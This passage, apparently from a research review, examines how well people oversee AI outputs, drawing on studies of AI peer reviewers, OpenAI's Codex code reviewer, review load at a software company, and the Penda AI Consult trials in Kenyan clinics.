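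Showing people an AI's confidence can also be harmful. *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study of how people check facts in AI-written answers. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. The researchers had more success using confidence to combine separate ratings by people and the AI, which gave better results than either alone. Confidence may therefore be more useful to a developer deciding whose verdict to use than to an expert forming one.

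#### Warnings

There is less evidence that general warnings help. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. EduPanel explicitly told all its experts to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, so with no comparison group, the effect of the instruction is unknown.

A warning that focuses on the advice coming from a machine may also address the wrong problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. This fits the code-review experiment, in which labelling revisions as AI-written made no detectable difference.

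#### Showing sources and reasons

In the DeepMind study, people's trust in the assistant was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence and left the verdict to them. This remedy gives the expert something to check, as a failing test case for a program does, instead of guidance on how much to trust the AI.

An AI's explanations are less reliable than sources because the model that made the mistake also produces the explanation. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time when they saw the biased model's predictions and 63.9% of the time when they also saw its explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

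Spitzer and colleagues found that the form of an explanation can matter. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. They kept the errors GPT-4 made naturally, and counted a radiologist as following the AI if her diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice.

| What the radiologists saw | AI's first choice correct | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
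|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed right advice slightly more often than those who saw a bare diagnosis, and followed wrong advice about as often. The list of five diagnoses was much worse. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes people feel they have considered every possibility, so they stop looking for other diagnoses. Critic models that produce long lists of possible flaws could have the same effect.

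The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than it looks in the table. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists in that group had better advice. The advantage remained when the researchers controlled for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they compared only cases on which all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, but that comparison excluded the cases where they expected the format to matter most.

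The rates for wrong advice rest on four to seven cases per group, and the cases differed between groups. The rates also do not show how often radiologists without AI made the same mistakes. In the simulated consultations, mistakes that participants would have made without AI accounted for most of the agreement with wrong suggestions. Radiologists with more and less than 12 years' experience showed broadly similar gains, but this comparison combined cases with right and wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, the real difference between experience levels appeared when the two were separated.

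## Tests of AI critiques on scientific papers

In most of the experiments with wrong advice, researchers knew the right answer in advance. In peer review, where specialists assess a colleague's paper before publication, there is rarely a known right answer. Peer review is otherwise similar to expert annotation, since a reviewer reads something that only a specialist can judge, lists its flaws and gives a verdict.

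Papers are also far longer than the programs CriticGPT reviewed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied 82 papers with a median main text length of 8,500 words, and most came with supplementary files and code. A reviewer may find a flaw only by comparing a sentence in the abstract with a table many pages later or with a line of code. Deciding whether the flaw matters can require knowing what researchers in a small subfield consider normal.

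There is also no agreed list of flaws to check a critic against. In the same 82 papers, only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which two committees separately judged the same submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A criticism that only the AI makes may be wrong, or it may identify a flaw that the human reviewers missed. Researchers have tried to settle this by planting errors in papers and by asking specialists to judge each criticism.

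### Planted errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. He drew them from 62 categories, ranging from statistical mistakes to conclusions that the study's design cannot support. His first set was too easy for the models, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. He then gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review services, and a language model checked which of their comments matched a planted error. These are some of the results:

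| System | Planted errors found | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 |
| All systems pooled | 93 | more than 3,600 |

Pooling helped because different systems found different errors. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, whereas repeated reviews did in the experiment with pull requests. But the systems also tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently at these rates, together they would almost certainly have found all 100.

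Litvak did not measure false positives, so the precision of these systems is unknown. In its best run, GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and found about seven planted errors. The other comments may describe real flaws in the original papers, nitpicks or hallucinated problems. An expert who spent five minutes on every comment would need more than four hours per paper. The pooled list is about seven times as long, although it must contain many repeats.

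Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the matching. He also sampled the categories evenly, although nobody knows how common each kind of error is in published psychology. Overall performance was similar on other papers, however. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on errors planted in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best system found 71.6% of the errors, and six models together found 83.3%. The researchers inspected 40 of the planted errors and considered 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous, so even a perfect critic might not have scored 100%.

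### The omissions that no system noticed

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions. From one paper, he removed the information about preregistration, a public plan that researchers file before they collect data. He also removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about both, because without them a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

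In the summary experiment, by contrast, most of the model's critiques were about missing content. The model had the source text, so it could look for points that the summary lacked. A summary also leaves out most of its source, so some omission is easy to find. Litvak's systems were given only the edited paper. To detect the deletion, they had to identify something that a psychology paper should contain but this one did not.

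Giving a model both the original and the edited document may not be enough for it to find particular deletions. Litvak points to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models given both versions struggled to identify the deleted passages.

An experiment in which AI agents reviewed student projects in statistical modelling suggests that a checklist can help. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a 13-item checklist and notes from the course. For about 13 of the 16 projects from one semester, this agent objected that the students had not compared their model with a simpler standard one. An agent without these materials never raised this as a major point. But a checklist, like a rubric, covers only what its author anticipated.

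### False alarms on unaltered papers

Researchers can also estimate how often critics raise false alarms by giving them the papers without planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and also tested critics on the unaltered copies. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. On the unaltered copies, 3% of its claims in astrophysics and 13% in machine learning were false. For most of the twelve systems, the share of false claims was below 10%.

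These rates are probably too low. A language model first extracted the claims from each review and set aside those that were tentative or open to interpretation. Software and other models then judged the rest, and claims with an ambiguous verdict did not count as false. People checked only one paper, and only for whether the systems had found its planted errors.

The rate of false claims also varied widely by kind of claim. Across the stronger systems, 30% of claims about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% of those in machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Experts should therefore be most suspicious when a critic reports a mistake in a derivation, and such reports can also be among the slowest to check.

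Authors' complaints about a public review service fit this concern about precision. Nguyen and colleagues used a model to classify why users had voted down 283 comments. The model attributed 39% of these votes to false positives, 17% to nitpicks and 15% to unreasonable demands for detail. It classified another 22% as votes against apparently correct comments that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures reflect the complaints of those who voted and don't measure how often the service was wrong.

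### Forty-five scientists judge human and AI reviews

Kim and colleagues took the second approach and asked specialists to judge criticisms of real papers. Each paper came from *Nature* or one of its sister journals, and its official reviews and pre-review manuscript were both public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files, the code and a web search that blocked the publisher's sites. Each model could make up to five criticisms per paper.

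Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2 and, if it scored above 0, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. For each paper, the scientist also named the best and worst human reviewer.

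| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the best human, while the other two models' leads could be due to chance.

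The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models on this measure, because it pushed them to choose their strongest points. Human reviewers could also list typos and small requests, which lowered their average. But the best human reviews contained about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2's reviews. An expert with little time might prefer GPT-5.2's short list, but an author who wants to find as many serious problems as possible would learn more from the best human review.

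#### What only one side raised

About 26% of the AI criticisms made points that appeared in none of the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, about the same share as for the other AI criticisms, but rated a slightly smaller share as highly significant.

The three models together made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, and 59% of those that had passed all three tests. They commented on the same part of the paper in 83% of cases, but often raised a different objection. The researchers used a language model to identify matching criticisms and corrected these estimates for its error rate.

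Different models often made the same point. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different reviewers. About 21% of the pairs matched when both reviewers were AIs, compared with 3% when both were human. Pooling different models helped more in Litvak's test, perhaps because those models could write long lists. Models limited to five criticisms each may mostly choose the same prominent problems. In that case, a second AI reviewer may add less than its score suggests.

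#### Typical mistakes

The scientists wrote 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that a model did not know the norms of the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing the details needed to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but the specialist explained that CERN keeps them internal and does not expect authors to release them. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

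In 37 comments, the scientists objected that a model had reported something as missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The specialist replied that the paper describes the correction in lines 489 to 496 and gives its equation. Kim and colleagues think such mistakes arise when a model has more files than fit in its working context and loses details as it summarises them. Telling critics to look harder for omissions could therefore produce more such false claims.

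### What a verdict of "correct" can establish

The percentages of criticisms rated correct depend on who rated them. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28 because both accepted most criticisms.

These two figures allow a more useful calculation. If both scientists accepted the same share of criticisms, that share must have been about 89%. They disagreed on 14.2%, so they both accepted about 82% and both rejected about 4%. This gives the chance that a second scientist would accept a criticism:

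| First scientist's verdict | Second scientist accepts |
|---|---|
| Not yet known | 89% |
| Correct | 92% |
| Incorrect | 64% |

A verdict of "correct" thus barely helps predict whether the next specialist will accept the criticism, because she would probably have accepted it anyway. A rejection is more informative, but she would still accept the criticism more often than not. A developer who discards every critique that one expert rejects would lose many that another expert would defend.

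As in other studies of agreement, both specialists can also be wrong, for instance if they accept a plausible claim without opening the supplementary files. The 86.2% figure for GPT-5.2 is the share of its criticisms that a specialist accepted, so its true precision could be higher or lower.

An expert's verdict is more useful when it cites evidence others can check. The specialist who cited lines 489 to 496 let readers settle the dispute about air pollution without relying on her authority. In the particle-physics case, both sides could agree that the details were missing and still disagree about whether that was a fault. In such cases, developers could ask experts separately whether the critic's factual statement is true and whether it matters in the field. Answers to the second question would still vary, since the scientists gave the same significance rating only 60% of the time.

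Even a reliable verdict of "correct" applies to one criticism and does not show that the review as a whole is complete.

### Flaws that critics add and flaws that need a specialist

The scientists also praised the AI reviewers in 132 comments, most often for checking statistics (45) and reading the submitted code (28). In a paper on using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 found that the main formula was ambiguous and that the code allowed two versions of it, so readers could not tell which one the paper had used. The specialist was impressed and admitted to not regularly inspecting code because it takes too long.

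A study of student projects supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues had four versions of Claude review 72 projects from a graduate course at the University of Michigan. The students had fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of a disease, to data collected over time. About five fellow students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their reviews.

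The agents found errors in code that ran without producing any warnings. One disease model counted recoveries where it should have counted new infections. In another project, the students had run a calculation on simulated data instead of the real data, which made their benchmark meaningless. The human reviewers also had access to the code but had not reported these problems.

The human reviewers raised 271 issues that all four agents missed. Of these, 29% concerned the argument, such as whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, and 28% concerned the interpretation of results. For example, when a wide range of values for a parameter fits the data almost equally well, the data may not be enough to determine its value. Human reviewers recognised this, while the agents tended to blame the fitting procedure. Another 22% of the missed issues concerned figures and presentation, 15% concerned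 ways to improve the model, and 6% depended on knowledge of the subject or the data.

Lee and colleagues tried several sets of instructions, including one that made the agent challenge its own findings. The instructions changed which technical problems the agents emphasised, but the agents still raised only 32% to 36% of the human reviewers' points on average. The study cannot show how the agents compare with experienced statisticians, since most of the reviewers were students. Its evidence for the agents' strengths is also weaker than its evidence for the reviewers' strengths, because the instructor verified the reviewers' points but nobody systematically verified the agents' additional findings.

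Professional reviewers show a similar pattern. Nguyen and colleagues combined human and AI comments on 70 machine-learning papers. People had written 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole.

AI critics add most when they look for flaws that someone can test for, such as a wrong variable in the code or two numbers that contradict each other. They may also have to consult a source outside the paper. In astrophysics, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues forced to read the cited papers found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. One of the other systems could have downloaded the cited papers but never did.

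Specialists still need to judge whether a method is acceptable in their field, whether a result supports the conclusion, and whether an accurate criticism is serious. They may also be the only ones to notice a missing safeguard.

### What reviewers changed after AI feedback

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) measured how reviewers responded to AI feedback in a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. They randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews. About an hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could send the reviewer private suggestions.

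The system criticised the review rather than the paper. It prompted reviewers to make vague comments more specific, pointed out passages that might answer their questions and flagged unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new flaws. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and it played no part in decisions about papers.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% in the control group. According to a model's estimate, they adopted about 12,200 of nearly 70,000 suggestions. Being selected for feedback lengthened reviews by an average of 14 words. Those who revised after receiving feedback added about 80 words, but they may have been more diligent to begin with.

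Some changes corrected a reviewer's misunderstanding. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama, and the feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about a newer version and a particular data set instead. Such feedback was rare because the system had to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong.

Other changes made reviews longer without improving the reviewer's judgment. One reviewer had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The system offered two sample questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review unchanged. This gave the authors something specific to answer, but the complaint was no more justified than before. If a reviewer wrongly believes that an experiment is missing, a request for more detail can make the false criticism longer and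 more convincing.

Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The researchers judged clarity, specificity and usefulness to authors, but did not test the criticisms against known errors. Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people who evaluate reviews are biased by their length.

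The effects on the rest of the process also do not show whether the feedback made reviews more accurate. Authors' replies were 6% longer when their reviewer had been selected for feedback, which could mean that the criticisms were clearer or that there was more to rebut. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly (32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others). More accurate reviews could have left the overall rate unchanged by raising some papers' chances of acceptance and lowering others'.

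A second randomised experiment, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), compared reviewers at the ICML conference who could use AI to understand papers and polish their text with reviewers who could not use it at all. Like the first, it found that reviews were longer when AI was allowed, by 5.5% to 7%, while scores and decisions were almost the same. Neither policy permitted AI critiques, and some reviewers broke the rules under both, so the result is weak evidence of what good critiques could achieve. A direct test would apply the design of the summary experiment to papers. There is room for improvement, since only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw in an earlier conference experiment that Kim, Deng and colleagues cite.

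## Observation of critique tools in software companies and clinics

Programmers and clinicians now use AI critics in their daily work, where mistakes arise naturally and colleagues or patients are waiting. Observing them over months can show whether they keep reading the critics' comments after the novelty wears off, which a short experiment cannot. But nobody has a list of the real errors, and there is often no similar group working without the critic for comparison. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, such as how often people act on a comment, all of which can mislead.

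### A code reviewer that favours precision

OpenAI has built an automated code reviewer into Codex, its programming agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who developed the tool, describe how it works in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. OpenAI sells the tool, which by October 2025 was reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request within the company.

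Developers tend to bypass a tool that bothers them with false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false or unimportant comments. They want each comment to be worth the reader's time, and they calculate its expected value as

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive only if p is greater than (V + F) / (S + F).

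Suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 5. A warning about a bug that would later take three hours to fix is worth showing if it has more than an 8% chance of being right. If a comment on a confusing name would save 12 minutes, it needs at least an 88% chance of being right. If a comment would save less than 10 minutes, the reviewer should leave it out even when it is certainly true. CriticGPT's search, by contrast, gave the same bonus for every highlighted passage, however minor the problem. The newer formula still treats each comment separately, so it doesn't count the harm if developers stop looking for bugs that the reviewer doesn't mention.

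The reviewer can also read the whole repository, meaning all of a project's files, and run the code. Most earlier tools gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. Suppose a change makes a function return prices in cents instead of dollars, while a function in another file still expects dollars. A model that sees only the changed lines will either miss the problem or warn that something elsewhere might break, and such warnings are often false alarms. A model with the whole repository can find the other function, run it and show the wrong total, which gives the developer a specific failure to check.

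OpenAI had people evaluate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that access to the repository and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and that special training improved it further.

### How often authors act on comments

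When the AI reviewer comments on a change at OpenAI, the author alters the code in 52.7% of cases. This figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that are correct), because an author may accept a trivial comment when Codex can make the edit, or ignore a correct one when a deadline is close. For example, authors would act on about 53% of comments if 90% were correct and they acted on 57% of the correct ones and 20% of the false ones. They would also act on 53% if only 40% were correct and they acted on 95% of the correct ones and 25% of the false ones.

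Authors acted on 46% of comments on code that Codex had written, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight isn't weakening, although they acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. They are concerned that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. If the model misses the kinds of mistake it tends to make, it will not comment on them, and the share of comments that authors act on may not change.

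In a separate test, the researchers measured the reviewer's recall on known bugs as they reduced the computing it could use. Recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. But an earlier AI reviewer had found the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test could not include a flaw that every version of the reviewer misses.

Other signs are favourable but weak. More than 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but this figure leaves out people who did not react. OpenAI has also seen fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but it gives no figure and had no comparison group. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

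### When output doubles and review falls behind

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same work, Trębacz warned that people lose reliable control if AI produces code faster than they can verify it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company where verification fell behind in this way. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer merges. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

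Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase, since the researchers' more cautious estimate of its effect is a factor of about 1.5. But reviewers had to handle the full increase, whatever its cause. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

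The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went, for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
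|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. They approved most of the additional pull requests without comment or did not review them.

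A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code and found nothing, or the AI may already have raised her objection, so her silence does not prove that she was careless. When people reviewed AI-written code, they wrote about 9% more comments than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and approval took about 20% longer. This suggests that they did not approve AI-written code automatically, although the company may have chosen simpler or harder tasks for AI.

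#### What stable merge and revert rates show

Two common measures of quality changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests that enter the product, as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they are of little use for judging how well reviewers were checking the code.

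A merge shows that a change passed review, so a stable merge rate can mean either that the code is as good as before or that reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it.

An invented example shows how little the revert rate might move. Suppose human reviewers find a serious bug in 5% of the changes they comment on. When the share of changes with comments falls from 39% to 21%, they catch nine fewer bugs per 1,000 changes. If the AI reviewer misses these bugs too, and developers revert one in ten of the faulty changes, the revert rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points. A rise that small would be almost impossible to see in the company's data.

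The researchers also looked for bug fixes that followed AI-written changes. In the 7 or 14 days after such a change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to add a feature there. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, according to one of the study's estimates, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The data can't show whether the extra fixes cleared up old faults or repaired new AI-written code. No similar company kept its human reviewers while adopting the same tools, so it is also unclear how many of the bugs that people stopped catching were caught by the AI reviewers.

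#### Human attention in open-source projects

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether people review AI-written code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this share stayed steady. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code. Many developers leave no trace of their AI use, so the comparison group probably includes some AI-written code.

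*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for work without AI. Explicit review is an imperfect measure of attention, since a maintainer can read a change carefully without leaving a record.

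Both studies measure how much human review happens, not whether AI review comments are right. The comparison described earlier, of ChatGPT's comments with those of human reviewers on 179 pull requests, comes closer to testing this, but it does not show how pull request authors would have responded.

### A critic in Kenyan clinics

A test in medicine had a better comparison group. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave an AI critic to some of its clinicians and not to others. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and treat patients largely on their own. Penda built the tool, AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red alert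 interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can keep her decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's use at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups it compares add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it and selected the 108 physicians who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know about the tool or which visits had involved it.

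Diagnostic errors were found 16% less often and treatment errors 13% less often when clinicians had AI Consult. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. The table also shows how well two physicians agreed on whether a visit contained an error, and how often they saw an error when AI Consult's last signal was green or red.

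| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors (95% interval) | Kappa between physicians | Errors after a green signal | Errors after a red signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41) | 0.26 | 15% | 33% |
| Tests ordered | 10% (1 to 19) | 0.29 | 31% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 0.23 | 21% | 46% |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 0.22 | 34% | 68% |

The low agreement does not by itself undermine the result. If physicians make random mistakes equally often in both groups, those mistakes make a real difference look smaller. Under simple assumptions, a kappa of 0.22 means the true difference in treatment errors is about twice the measured one.

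Shared mistakes are more worrying because they can create a difference between the groups where none exists. The physicians judged only the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490). If two clinicians asked a patient the same questions but only one wrote down the answers, because an alert prompted her to, she would appear to have made fewer errors. A rater who makes the same mistake as the tool about the right treatment will likewise count a harmful change as an improvement. Only 29 of the 108 physicians came from Kenya, and some clinicians complained that the tool did not follow Kenyan guidelines.

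Ratings by OpenAI's models on the same task showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did, with GPT-4.1's showing a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be an effect of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy one language model, and another then graded those notes.

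#### Getting clinicians to respond to alerts

At first, most clinicians who could see AI Consult's red alerts corrected the flagged problems little more often than clinicians who could not see them. The tool ran invisibly for the comparison group, so Penda knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits initially ended with a problem still marked red.

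Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others, which is good evidence that those with the tool were responding to the alerts. But a clinician can clear an alert by changing the treatment or just by adding a sentence that the model accepts, and either one lowers the rate.

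The share of visits in which the first signal was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Clinicians may have learned to avoid mistakes, or to write notes that the tool would not flag. But among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end of the study, which could be an early sign that they were ignoring the tool.

The timing of alerts also mattered. In an early version, they came when clinicians sent patients to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were reluctant to change it. Penda also made the tool more lenient about missing details in patients' histories, because acting on every such red alert would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians took notes. In the main study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, so some of the improvement may come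 from the extra time.

#### Effects on patients

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure. Patients whose medication the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that some patients were satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted.

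In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial whose main measure was patient outcomes. The trial included 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research, and two authors hold stock options in Penda.

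The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each case. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The adjustment reversed the raw difference, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other.

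The trial is strong evidence against a large short-term benefit, but a modest one remains possible. The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, and its result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Some members of the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began.

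A two-week outcome measure can also miss serious errors that AI Consult helped to avoid. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect and says she would otherwise have sent the child home. If she had, and the child had shown no new symptoms within 14 days, the trial might never have recorded the mistake.

The ratings of written records again favoured AI Consult. Reviewers more often judged the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news item from a centre where some of the researchers work, leads with this result. But the researchers detected no difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, in malaria prescriptions or in the treatment of high blood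 pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they don't rule out an improvement, but they suggest caution about judging decisions from notes alone.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to avoid this problem in their evaluation at two Nigerian clinics, since the result of a blood test does not depend on how well the clinician writes.

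#### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

Experts in the Kenyan trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Using full acceptance to measure the tool's precision would therefore have given a figure that was far too low.

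The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians departed from the advice in 805 cases, and the experts considered between 11% and 35% of these departures justified, depending on how many of the 284 were cases of full compliance. However, the experts did not see the patients. One clinician in the earlier study complained of red alerts for injections even after she had recorded that the patient could not keep medicine down.

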